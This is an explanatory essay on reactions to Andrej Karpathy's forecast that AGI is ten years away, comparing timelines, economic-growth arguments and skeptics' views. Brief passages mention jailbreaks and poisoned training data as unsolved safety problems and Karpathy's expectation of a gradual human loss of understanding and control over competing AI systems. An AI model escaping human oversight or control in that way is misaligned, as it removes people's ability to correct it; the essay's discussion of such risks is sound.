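# Reactions to Andrej Karpathy's forecast that AGI is a decade away

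## What did Karpathy forecast, and how far was it from other forecasts?

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in a podcast interview that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any paid work a person can do, was about ten years away. He thought this figure was optimistic. The remark drew an unusual amount of comment. Some people in the technology industry took it as an admission that companies had oversold their products, and some critics of AI claimed Karpathy as an ally.

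Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. He was building an education company, Eureka Labs, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. Patel published the interview as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, dated 17 October 2025 in his archive. It runs for almost two and a half hours, and the ten-year figure comes up in the first three minutes.

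### Agents and AGI

Patel opened by asking about the slogan "the year of agents". Executives at OpenAI and the software company Salesforce had used it for 2025 around the start of that year, as Holmes (2025) recalled in *A Reality Check on Agents*. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work by itself, usually a large language model (LLM, a neural network trained to predict text) with access to tools such as a browser or a code editor. Karpathy could not remember who had coined the phrase, but it struck him as over-prediction, and he proposed "the decade of agents" instead.

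He had been saying this for months before the October forecast. Global Advisors, a consultancy, quotes his post of 23 January 2025, in which he called 2025 to 2035 the decade of agents and imagined people setting up whole organisations of them to run a company. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, summed up the end of Karpathy's June talk to startup founders as a call for less "AGI 2027" and fewer flashy demos.

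Karpathy set a high standard for agents. He told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern one would hire, and to ask when one would rather give the work to Claude or Codex, the agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, than to that person. In October 2025 he thought nobody would. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted only the day before that 2025 was the year of agents. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post with the same title as the interview, Willison (2025) noted that he and Karpathy defined the word differently. Willison meant coding agents that run tools in a loop, which already existed and worked well. He agreed that replacements for human staff were not coming in 2025, so much of the disagreement between "year" and "decade" comes from the different definitions.

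Karpathy kept the definition of AGI he remembered from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He complained that people had since dropped physical work from it, a large concession because he guessed that purely digital knowledge work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought that guess was far too low. His own rough estimate, based on figures a chatbot gave him, was nearer 75% of economic value. Neither number is a reliable measurement, but the gap between them shows how much depends on whether "AGI" includes physical jobs.

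It is not entirely clear whether Karpathy expected useful agents or AGI to take ten years. In the interview he said it would take a decade to fix the faults of digital agents, while the episode's title applied the decade to AGI. Mowshowitz also found this unclear. He thought a decade was "an eternity" for a useful agent but merely slow for full AGI, and he supposed that an agent good enough for Karpathy would more or less have to be an AGI. That is probably the right reading, since Karpathy also mentioned arbitrary jobs and machinery for acting in the physical world in his later clarification.

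### Why ten years

When Patel asked why AGI would take a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy began with what agents lacked. They were not intelligent enough, they were not multimodal enough (they dealt poorly with anything other than text), and they could not operate a computer the way an office worker does. They also lacked continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what one learns on the job. Each new session starts from the same trained state. Karpathy compared this with human sleep, when he supposes the brain works the day's events into long-term memory. He speculated that an AI might do something similar with a small set of extra parameters for each user.

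Patel was sympathetic to this view. In an essay that June on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he had written that his own timelines lengthened after he spent many hours trying to get useful work out of LLMs, such as tidying transcripts. He still put the opposing case to Karpathy, that continual learning might simply emerge if developers trained models across many sessions and rewarded them for remembering, but Karpathy was not persuaded. A list of missing abilities does not by itself give a date for AGI, however. Patel said he had no idea whether continual learning would take five, ten or fifty years, and Karpathy did not estimate any of the items separately.

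Karpathy drew a rough rate of progress from self-driving cars, which he describes as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. A good demonstration reaches only the first nine. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten and, in his experience, takes the same amount of work as the first, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as reaching 90% did.

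Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines of reliability in about five years. At that pace, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, and ten years would add four to six. Karpathy did not make this calculation himself. He also did not say how reliable agents were in 2025 or how reliable they must become before an employer prefers them to a person, and a forecast based on this pace would need both. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it takes the same amount of time only if the effort per year stays constant, and Patel mentioned in the same conversation that the world's computing capacity for AI might grow tenfold within a year or two.

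Patel had other doubts about the analogy. He argued that much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which LLMs now supply from the start, so moving an AI into a new line of work might resemble moving a finished car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that LLMs supplied so much of this, because they were still fallible and had gaps nobody had mapped. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. But he maintained that a mistake in serious software can leak the personal data of millions of people, so production code needs its nines of reliability too, though casual programming does not.

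Taken literally, the analogy with self-driving suggests that AGI is more than ten years away. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations of self-driving to the 1980s, including a Carnegie Mellon University truck in 1986, and he had a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in 2014. Eleven years later he still considered the job unfinished, because the fleets were small and uneconomical and he suspected that people in remote centres were doing more of the work than passengers realised. The analogy doesn't show whether the agents of 2025 were as far along as that Waymo was in 2014, but if they were, a decade would be a hopeful estimate.

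Another of his reasons concerned the speed of AI research. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a complete small ChatGPT-like system, and coding agents had helped him little. They were fine for routine code and for rewriting one component in Rust, a language he knew less well, where he could check the result against tests and a version he understood. Elsewhere they kept reverting to the usual design. For example, he had written his own routine to synchronise eight processors during training, and the models kept suggesting the standard library component he had deliberately left out.

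Patel linked this weakness to forecasts of AGI. The best-known argument for very early AGI is that AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own development. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, relies on this argument and has automated research leading quickly to superintelligence. If models are weakest at code nobody has written before, they are weakest at the work most important to that scenario. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". The argument removes one reason to expect AGI as early as 2027, but it does not favour 2035 over 2031 or 2045. It was also based on the tools available that autumn, and The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported three months later that he had changed his mind about them.

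Karpathy openly based the number on intuition. He had spent about 15 years in the field watching how predictions turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but hard, and he said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me".

The rest of the conversation suggests some of what went into the average. Karpathy recalled years in which researchers, including some at OpenAI, trained agents on video games in the hope of reaching general intelligence, which he now considers a misstep. At OpenAI, he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, and it failed because language models had to come first. He also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists, whose numbers have since grown. He assumed that progress would continue at its old pace. When he rebuilt a 1989 image-recognition network with the algorithms of 33 years later,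 the error fell by half, and further gains also required more data and computation. He concluded that everything improves together and that no single advance dominates. Someone with the same experience who expected progress to accelerate would forecast a shorter time.

### The post on X

Karpathy published a long clarification on X the day after the interview, and 18 October is the best-supported date for it. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes the post with that date, and Blockchain.News' *Andrej Karpathy Discusses AGI Timelines, LLM Agents, and AI Industry Trends* (2025) carries a timestamp of 8:23 p.m. on the 18th. Willison linked to the post in an update to his own entry of that day, though he could have added the update later. A later blog series, *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, dates the post to 21 October, possibly because *Fortune* ran its story about the interview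 that day.

In the post, Karpathy described his timelines as "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at an AI house party in San Francisco or read in one's Twitter feed, but still "quite optimistic" compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". Roytburg (2025), in the *Fortune* article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quoted Karpathy's remark in the same post that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

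He also listed the work that remained. According to Blockchain.News' summary, this included a lot of grunt work and integration, sensors and actuators for the physical world, adaptation by society, and safety problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data. Smarter models would help with some of this, but robots need hardware, and institutions change at their own speed. So the forecast did not depend only on how fast models gain intelligence, which is what most people with short timelines have in mind.

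Karpathy expected AI to take further time to spread through the economy. He told Patel that he did not expect employers to replace people at once, even in call centres, where the work is digital and repetitive. He pictured AI taking 80% of the calls while people handled the rest and each supervised about five AIs. He would wait a year or two before believing even that, in case firms began to rehire. Law and insurance would have to catch up, as they have had to with driverless cars. He expected economic growth to stay near 2% a year throughout.

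### Other forecasts in October 2025

If Karpathy's ten years is 5 to 10 times as long as the house-party guests' forecasts, they expect AGI in one to two years, between October 2026 and October 2027. Some prominent people have publicly given similar timelines. Roytburg reported dates from Elon Musk, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, collected the latest statements of three other people who worked on its forecasts: Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. Several of these dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The last column of the table shows Karpathy's ten years divided by the number of whole calendar years from 2025 to each person's date.

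| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Years from 2025 | Karpathy's ten years as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AGI | 2025 or 2026 | 0–1 | 10 or more |
| Amodei | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | 1–2 | 5–10 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI or a similar outcome | median 2029 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Jurkovic | AI able to automate over 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 | median about 4 years away | 4 | 2.5 |
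| Altman | AI that surpasses any human in any specialty | by 2030 | up to 5 | 2 or more |
| Lifland | AGI | median about 2032 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Mowshowitz's circle | AGI | 4 to 10 years away | 4–10 | 1–2.5 |

Only Musk's and Amodei's forecasts fall within or beyond the range Karpathy gave. Kokotajlo, lead author of the year's most famous short-timeline scenario, had moved his median from 2028 to 2029 by August, and Lifland's median was only three years earlier than Karpathy's date. "Those house parties must be crazy," Mowshowitz wrote, and told his readers to do the math.

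Karpathy may still have described the views around him correctly. A writer for Understanding AI had attended a conference in Berkeley that same month where many attendees were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is near, though nobody seems to have tallied when they expected it. Bold claims also get more attention than careful ones at parties and on social media. Karpathy could therefore be right about the talk he was hearing, even if his own forecast was much closer to those that people had worked out and published.

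The multiples are rough for two other reasons. Karpathy gave a single figure with no probabilities, whereas a median is the middle of a wide range of possible dates. FutureSearch quotes Lifland as giving a 15 to 20% chance of AGI by 2027 alongside the median of 2032. One person can also give several dates. TBPN Digest's *Karpathy says AGI is a decade away* (2025) pointed out that Karpathy's ten years agreed with what Altman had written in a September 2024 blog post.

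The forecasts are hard to compare mainly because they don't all concern the same event, and FutureSearch warned that it was not always clear which outcome the *AI 2027* forecasters meant. Jurkovic's milestone covers only remote jobs. Altman's is stricter than Karpathy's because it requires AI to beat the best human in every specialty, but it is also looser because it concerns intelligence, so a machine could meet it without being able to do physical work. Miessler's (2025) first objection in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* concerns the definition of AGI. If Karpathy's ten years include physical work, he would presumably expect an AI that does only digital work somewhat sooner, and his forecast would be closer to Jurkovic's or Kokotajlo's than the table shows.

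The forecast dates have also changed. In November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). On the same episode, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, five years later than Karpathy's date for AGI.

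## Why did Silicon Valley hear bad news, and what did people with short timelines reply?

*Fortune* covered the interview twice in two days and interpreted it differently each time. On 20 October, Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI*, presented it as a sign to employees who feared for their jobs that agents were still far from ready. A day later, Roytburg asked in her headline whether Karpathy had popped the AI bubble. She quoted Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs the prediction-market company TradeFox: "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will."

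John Coogan, a host of the technology show TBPN, wrote that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". A few weeks earlier, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), had called LLMs a dead end, also on Patel's podcast. Coogan added that it was time to sell AI stocks and invest in "food, water, shelter, and guns". TBPN Digest lists that advice among the signs of panic, but Mowshowitz's longer quotation from the post makes it plain that Coogan was joking, since he goes on to call the steam engine "mid".

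Investors were calmer. On the Monday after the interview, Amazon's shares rose by 1.3%, according to TBPN Digest, even though its cloud service was down that day. The entrepreneur Danielle Fong remarked that "narrative bubbles pop more easily than market bubbles". Oracle, which depended more on OpenAI than most companies did, fell by nearly 5%, but nobody in these accounts attributes the fall to Karpathy, and one day's prices aren't enough to show whether he caused it.

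### Why ten years sounded bearish

Oracle had taken on roughly $300 billion of construction over five years, expecting OpenAI's revenue to pay for it. TBPN Digest estimated that data centres lose their value within three to five years, and that the industry was spending $10 to $15 for every dollar of near-term revenue. An investor who counts on AGI to close that gap needs it to arrive before the equipment wears out. If AGI comes in 2035, the owner of a data centre built in 2025 will have to replace the equipment two or three times before then.

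When Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, the same ten years sounded like good news. Mowshowitz thought the difference was one of tone, since Altman made a decade sound like hardly any time and people took Karpathy to mean there was plenty of time.

But Karpathy's date was bad news mainly for people whose plans assumed AGI would come sooner. A data centre can pay for itself without AGI if it has enough customers, and Karpathy had not said that AI would be useless until 2035. He told Patel that he was bullish on the technology and unsure whether the industry was overbuilding. The following summer, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the sector's investment for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). That investment would need about the same amount in revenue every year, far more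 than the companies were then earning. He also found that some AI chips were still in full use six to eight years after their manufacture, and that the rent for a 2022 Nvidia chip had gone up by half since December. He thought the industry might become profitable without superintelligence if those trends lasted another couple of years.

TBPN Digest reported on 20 October that no major laboratory had publicly disputed the interview. It said it was unclear whether the labs agreed with Karpathy or just didn't want to draw more attention to the interview. The detailed replies came from people outside the labs.

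### Whether progress will accelerate

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected most to Karpathy's assumption that the field would keep moving at its old pace. He argued that investment had become enormous, developers kept finding new things to scale up, and AI was already helping to build better AI. He found it "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025.

If AGI needs ten years of work at the 2025 pace of research, doubling that pace immediately would cut the time to five years, and doubling it in 2030 would cut it to seven and a half. Either would move Karpathy's date to the early 2030s. To reach AGI by 2026 or 2027, in line with the one- to two-year timelines of the San Francisco house parties, research would have to go five to ten times as fast from the start. Even these dates are optimistic, because faster research doesn't build robots or change institutions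 at the same rate.

Karpathy accepted that AI helps AI researchers. He told Patel that engineers had been getting similar help for decades from compilers, search engines and code editors, and that coding agents continue the same smooth curve. On this view, the past pace of progress already includes the effect of such tools.

There is some evidence for this. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, but research did not go eight times faster. Wiblin says that on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, Claude Mythos, a much larger model, was six months' progress in three. Staff then used Mythos heavily in their research for two months, and the next version was back on the old trend. These are only two data points, as he says, but they fit the explanation that Mythos was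 better because it was bigger.

One likely reason is that experiments still have to wait for computing time, however quickly a researcher can write the code. The problems also get harder. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now take an afternoon, but that the time saved had only kept progress roughly constant. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the first *AI 2027* model left out this effect, and that including it moved the forecast dates back by one to two years.

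But the old pace is not so steady either. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index, and Wiblin reads it as rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before. In January he suspected that much of the gain came from letting models think longer before answering, which is expensive to repeat on the same scale, but by July he thought this had mattered less than people believed. Mowshowitz therefore seems right that a constant pace is a poor default. His other argument, that everything from multicellular life to the industrial revolution has come at ever shorter intervals, is much weaker, because people choose the milestones in such lists and tend to remember more of the recent ones.

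AI can also only speed up AI research if companies use it for that. In its reply to the interview, FutureSearch found that only Anthropic was concentrating on this, while OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products. It counted this as light evidence for a slower takeoff than *AI 2027* describes. It also told readers that, for experts, Karpathy's case against short timelines was better than its own. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch liked Karpathy's "middleground take", though he placed himself closer to the views at the house parties. FutureSearch also collected dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland had given before the interview, so those dates are not replies to it.

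### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Karpathy told Patel that he expected progress to come from every component at once, or "everything plus 20%". Mowshowitz agreed that improving everything together is efficient but denied that it is necessary. He asked readers to imagine keeping one ingredient, such as the architecture, as it was in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, while giving everything else modern methods and a modern budget. He didn't say how good the resulting model would be. Presumably he thinks it would be far better than GPT-3. If it would be, a developer can work around a weak component by spending more on the others.

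He applied the same thinking to continual learning. Amodei has argued that a model could simply keep everything it needs in its context window, the text it can consult while it works. Mowshowitz thought developers had made remarkably little effort in this direction. A reader replied under his post with the example of Super Mario. A new player runs into the first enemy and dies, remembers to jump the next time, and by the third attempt jumps without thinking. The reader argued that a model that only looks things up in its context would be like an amnesiac checking a book before every move, and that a longer book wouldn't turn the lesson into a skill.

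The new coding agents at the end of 2025 were a partial test of this disagreement, and the result favored Mowshowitz. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles before the agents arrived. As far as he could tell, developers had used more data and computation, and errors at each step became rare enough for the agents to finish long jobs. But this happened in programming, where a computer can check whether an answer works and reward the model for it. Most office work can't be checked this way, so getting around the obstacles may cost far more there.

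### The dispute over 2% growth

Several people found Karpathy's date easier to accept than his forecast that economic growth would stay near 2% a year even after AGI arrived. The growth forecast seemed to conflict with his definition of AGI as a system that can do all paid work.

He based this on earlier technologies. He told Patel that he had looked for AI in the figures for GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, and had then looked for computers and mobile phones. "You can't find them in GDP," he said. He said such inventions spread slowly and improve a lot along the way, as the iPhone did after launching without an App Store. Their effects therefore average out into the same curve, and he thought AI's would too.

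Patel answered that AGI differs from a phone because it is labour. Billions of additional capable minds could start companies, invent things and, like skilled immigrants, work out for themselves where they fitted in. Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of people and were catching up on capital. He added that the Industrial Revolution had raised growth from 0.2% to 2% without any single magical invention. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced, but he suspected that Patel was assuming a sudden jump, a "God in a box". He also wondered how good the records from before the Industrial Revolution were.

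That last doubt doesn't help his argument much, because growth must have sped up at some point. If income per person had grown by 2% a year between 1500 and 1800, people in 1500 would have lived on less than a three-hundredth of what people had in 1800, and they would have starved.

The podcaster Liron Shapira shared Patel's frustration. He pointed out that all growth so far has taken place while human thinking ability stayed the same. By Shapira's account, Karpathy acknowledged the point but kept his intuition about 2% growth. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that past growth had been faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself had risen. Shapira accepted the correction, which if anything supports his argument.

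Karpathy answered the claim that AGI is unlike earlier machines by saying that computers and self-driving cars also do work that people used to do, and it was still "business as usual". The cars are a poor example. Mowshowitz gives Waymo 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, against roughly 100 million weekly taxi and app-hailed rides in the United States. That is a quarter of one percent of the market, too small a share to expect a visible effect on GDP. Computers are a better example, but they took over only particular kinds of calculation and left the rest of the work to people, while AGI as Karpathy defines it would be able to do the rest too.

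Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote to Karpathy that by even very conservative estimates, AGI would more than double American GDP within a short period. His post appears on SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Ryan Greenblatt's profile on X*. An economy growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, and doubling in 20 years requires growth of about 3.5% a year. Greenblatt asked which step Karpathy rejected.

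He could argue that AI won't do everything, at least at first. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones's example of what happens when machines transform only one part of an economy. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Corn became very cheap as farming improved, but people didn't want unlimited amounts of it, so the effect on GDP was modest.

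The size of AI's economic effect depends on how much of the economy's work it can do. In a simple model, the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, AI does one share of it for almost nothing, and the people who used to do that share move into the rest. If the share is 10 to 20%, which was Karpathy's guess for purely digital work, output ends up 11 to 25% higher, adding between half a percentage point and just over one point to annual growth over 20 years. If the share is 75%, the figure Mowshowitz preferred, output quadruples and annual growth rises by about seven points over the same period. If AI does all the work, the model puts no limit on output, so the limit has to come from something other than labour, such as energy or land.

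So growth of 2% or a little more is a reasonable forecast for the digital AI that Karpathy mostly talked about, but it is very hard to defend for AGI as he defined it, once people are widely using it. He can still say that wide use might take a long time, because firms and laws adapt slowly. Mowshowitz thought slow diffusion would lead to the same outcome a few years later. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, goes further in *My AI Opinions*. He expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading, because AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level in a few years in many fields and the remaining gap is smaller. If he is right, the economy will not get the decades of gradual adjustment that Karpathy's 2% depends on. However, Alexander was not replying to Karpathy, and his argument depends on the acceleration that the two sides already disagree about.

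### Replacing average workers

Miessler, a security specialist who writes about AI, thought Karpathy was right about LLMs but focused on the wrong thing. Since 2023 he has used "AGI" for an AI system that can replace human knowledge workers, and his test is whether companies actually replace them. Such a system includes both the model and the surrounding software, which finds documents, manages memory and supplies instructions. His example was Claude Code, which he guessed helped programmers about five times as much at its launch as the bare models did. He thought most of its later improvement came from the surrounding software.

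He also thinks the standard is low. A company selling artificial workers only needs them to outperform the bottom half of office workers, who by his estimate had not improved at all since ChatGPT came out. With trillions of dollars going into the attempt, he expected AGI in this sense before 2028, "because it won't matter" whether anyone has solved Karpathy's problems by then.

Miessler's argument about systems is good, but it doesn't justify a 2028 date. Claude Code works in programming, the field Karpathy thought was best set up for AI. Code is text, and programmers already had tools that show every change an agent makes, but nobody had built the equivalent for slides. Patel added that his friend Andy Matuschak couldn't get the models to write good flashcards, even though that task is purely text. Miessler's dates also vary. When he describes the harm he fears, he allows "the next 5-10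 years" for AI to replace the bottom half, a range that includes Karpathy's decade.

Miessler's deadline is still a year away, and figures from the summer of 2026 are mixed. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of well-defined tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were themselves AI models. On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of messy office work with thousands of files, the same model fully completed only about 3% of tasks. Wiblin gives no human score for comparison, and a mediocre employee might not finish everything either, which is Miessler's point.

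Miessler and Karpathy could both turn out right. By 2028 companies might have replaced many average office workers with systems that still can't learn on the job or lift a box. Even if both men observed the partly automated call centre that Karpathy imagined, Miessler could call it replacement because some people lost their jobs, while Karpathy could say it isn't AGI because others still work there. The arguments over acceleration and growth, by contrast, are about what will happen, so agreeing on definitions wouldn't resolve them.

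### Ten years as a short time

Some people accepted the ten-year forecast and asked why anyone found it reassuring. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wanted people to agree both that much of current AI is slop with misleading marketing and that "staggering AI transformation", possibly including human extinction, is five to 20 years away and "merits major policy action now". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the anti-hype position. He called the situation "very alarming" and doubted that ten years would be enough to prepare.

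This is a reason not to take Karpathy's date as a sign of safety, but it isn't evidence against the date itself, and it would apply just as well to 2032 or 2038. In such debates, Mowshowitz kept seeing people argue that AGI will take ten years and come gradually, which may well be true, and then conclude, without justification, that life will stay normal and that nobody need worry about losing control of AGI.

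Despite his longer timeline, Karpathy told Patel that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of understanding and control, as people hand more work to competing systems that few of them can follow. Mowshowitz noticed that Karpathy offered no way to prevent this, and according to SuperX, Greenblatt asked him what people should do to reduce the risk.

Neither Wildeford nor Miles estimated how much time preparation needs. Wiblin thought two years would be nowhere near enough and that ten "isn't comfortable either". He took the idea from the policy researcher Helen Toner, who had observed in 2025 that "long" timelines had become remarkably short, because even some longtime skeptics now spoke of about a decade.

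## Did skeptics find the forecast too optimistic, or take it as support?

Skeptics mostly took the forecast as support. Karpathy had called ten years optimistic by the standards of AI's skeptics, but hardly any of them seem to have objected that it was too soon, so the description of the forecast as "bullish" is mainly his own. Two days after the interview, Miessler wrote that many people thought it had proved Gary Marcus right.

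Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for nearly 30 years, also took the forecast as support for his view. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025), he listed Karpathy's interview with four other events of that summer and autumn, including the release of GPT-5, which he thought "came late and fell short", and Sutton's agreement with Marcus's criticism of LLMs. He concluded that AGI is not imminent and that LLMs are "not the royal road" to it.

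The interview supports Marcus on when AGI will arrive, since Karpathy thought it was ten years off and that agents were nowhere near replacing an intern. It gives much less support to Marcus's view of LLMs. Karpathy told Patel, "I think this will work," as quoted in Understanding AI. He called reinforcement learning "terrible" because it scores thousands of reasoning steps only by whether the final answer was right, whereas a person can look back and find the step that went wrong. But he expected researchers to fix this with a major update to the algorithms for LLMs, followed by "three or four or five more".

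After four to six major updates, an LLM might have little in common with those of 2025, and if it reached AGI, Marcus could say it was no longer an LLM. Karpathy could agree with the 76% of AI experts in one survey who thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. He and Marcus differ more clearly over whether the industry's spending is wasted. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, an earlier conversation with the software engineer Grady Booch, Marcus said that the field was wasting funding and young talent on an approach that was probably wrong. Karpathy expected the industry to "gobble up" the data centres it was building.

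The computer scientist Cal Newport also read Karpathy as supporting Marcus, who had told him that LLMs would never be capable of the work companies had promised from agents. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport wrote that Karpathy "implicitly agreed" when he spoke of a decade of agents. But Marcus had ruled out what Karpathy expected to take a decade. All three do agree that the agents of 2025 were poor outside programming. Newport's example is ChatGPT Agent, which spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

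Marcus's own dates don't conflict with 2035 either, though they also allow for AGI arriving several decades later. He ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, and in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* he stood by an older prediction that it would not arrive by 2029. In his introduction to the conversation with Booch, he wrote that AGI would come eventually, "quite possibly before the end of this century".

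A reader's comment under Marcus's post comes closer to a complaint. The reader translated "AGI is a decade away" as an admission that nobody knows what AGI is, how to make it or when it will come, followed by a request for more money. On this reading, the forecast is meaningless rather than too early. Ed Zitron, another well-known critic, expects OpenAI to collapse within a few years because its models cost more to run than they earn. Karpathy is more optimistic than Zitron, but they differ over the value of the technology, and Zitron's argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

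### Skeptics with longer timelines

Some people expect AGI well after 2035. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said in 2024 that his own research programme would need at least a decade, and probably much more, to reach human-level AI. The decade Karpathy forecast is LeCun's minimum, though LeCun spoke a year before Karpathy's interview and so wasn't reacting to it.

One online skeptic who cited the interview put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. This doesn't strictly contradict Karpathy's date of 2035, but the skeptic clearly expected a longer wait. For AGI to be as likely as not by the end of 2035, its yearly chance of arriving would have to jump from less than 0.02% before 2033 to about 20% afterward. Yet the skeptic treated Karpathy as an authority and never called him too optimistic. The skeptic also wondered whether Karpathy's decade applied only to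 useful agents, which would put AGI even further away.

The argument for such low odds is that AI learns far too slowly. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Developers have made up for this with huge amounts of data, but many jobs produce little. Psychotherapy sessions, for example, are rarely recorded because they are private. Work also keeps changing, and a system that needs thousands of examples to learn each change will always be behind.

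More computing power may not close the gap. The skeptic cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another scale-up of LLM reinforcement learning as large as the one developers had already done would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that developers can repeat what they did in 2024 and 2025, but a weaker reason to rule out AGI by 2032, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same computation.

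Critics replied that AI can automate work without learning as efficiently as people do. A system that learns slowly can still be worth using if it works faster than a person and costs much less. This seems right for AGI as Karpathy defines it, which is based on how well a system does the work. The skeptic's stricter definition requires a system to learn new things from as few examples as a person needs.

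The two sides then argued about self-driving cars. The skeptic quoted Karpathy's doubts about how many people were helping Waymo's cars from remote centres. A critic said the company's published crash data showed that its cars were already far safer than human drivers. The skeptic answered that Waymo restricts where its cars drive, and that a parked car is safe too. The skeptic added that if the cars could do everything a driver does, they would be taking over driving entirely.

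Waymo shows that a system can do real work without learning as people do, which counts against the skeptic's claim that only a human-like learner could automate labour. But Waymo has done this only within chosen areas, while AGI as Karpathy defines it has to do the whole job. Karpathy used self-driving to show how long a solvable problem can take, whereas the skeptic used it as evidence that the method itself was inadequate.

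Another critic agreed that LLMs would never become AGI and expected AGI somewhat later than 2032, but still thought the skeptic's odds of one in a thousand were absurdly confident. The critic argued that LLMs were little more than a paper or two in 2018 and could pass doctoral exams and solve olympiad problems seven years later, so some other obscure method might develop just as fast. The skeptic answered that neural networks had taken about four decades to go from the invention of backpropagation, their standard training method, to their breakthrough in image recognition. Examples like these can support almost any date, and the skeptic eventually admitted to relying on intuition. Karpathy's ten-year forecast is also an intuition, but he didn't give it thousand-to-one odds.

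The skeptic also claimed that no LLM had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. That is no longer true. By July 2026, Wiblin was reporting that AI models were making breakthroughs on famous mathematical problems.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

FutureSearch also expected slow progress, but it thought LLMs might well reach AGI. For *AI 2027*, it had forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". A company with this system could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer. People could still choose what to research, so the system would not need to be as capable as AGI.

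FutureSearch later said that it had expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median as 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. Counting from April 2025, FutureSearch's wait is roughly three times Jurkovic's but less than twice Lifland's, so the dates only partly support the claim. The claim better fits the forecasts for the stages that remain after a model can do a realistic eight-hour coding task in a controlled test.

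| Remaining stage | FutureSearch's estimate, months | Co-authors' estimate, months |
|---|---|---|
| Making large changes to very large codebases | 11 | 3 |
| Working from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Unforeseen difficulties, such as coordinating many agents | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Total | 57.5 | 18.3 |

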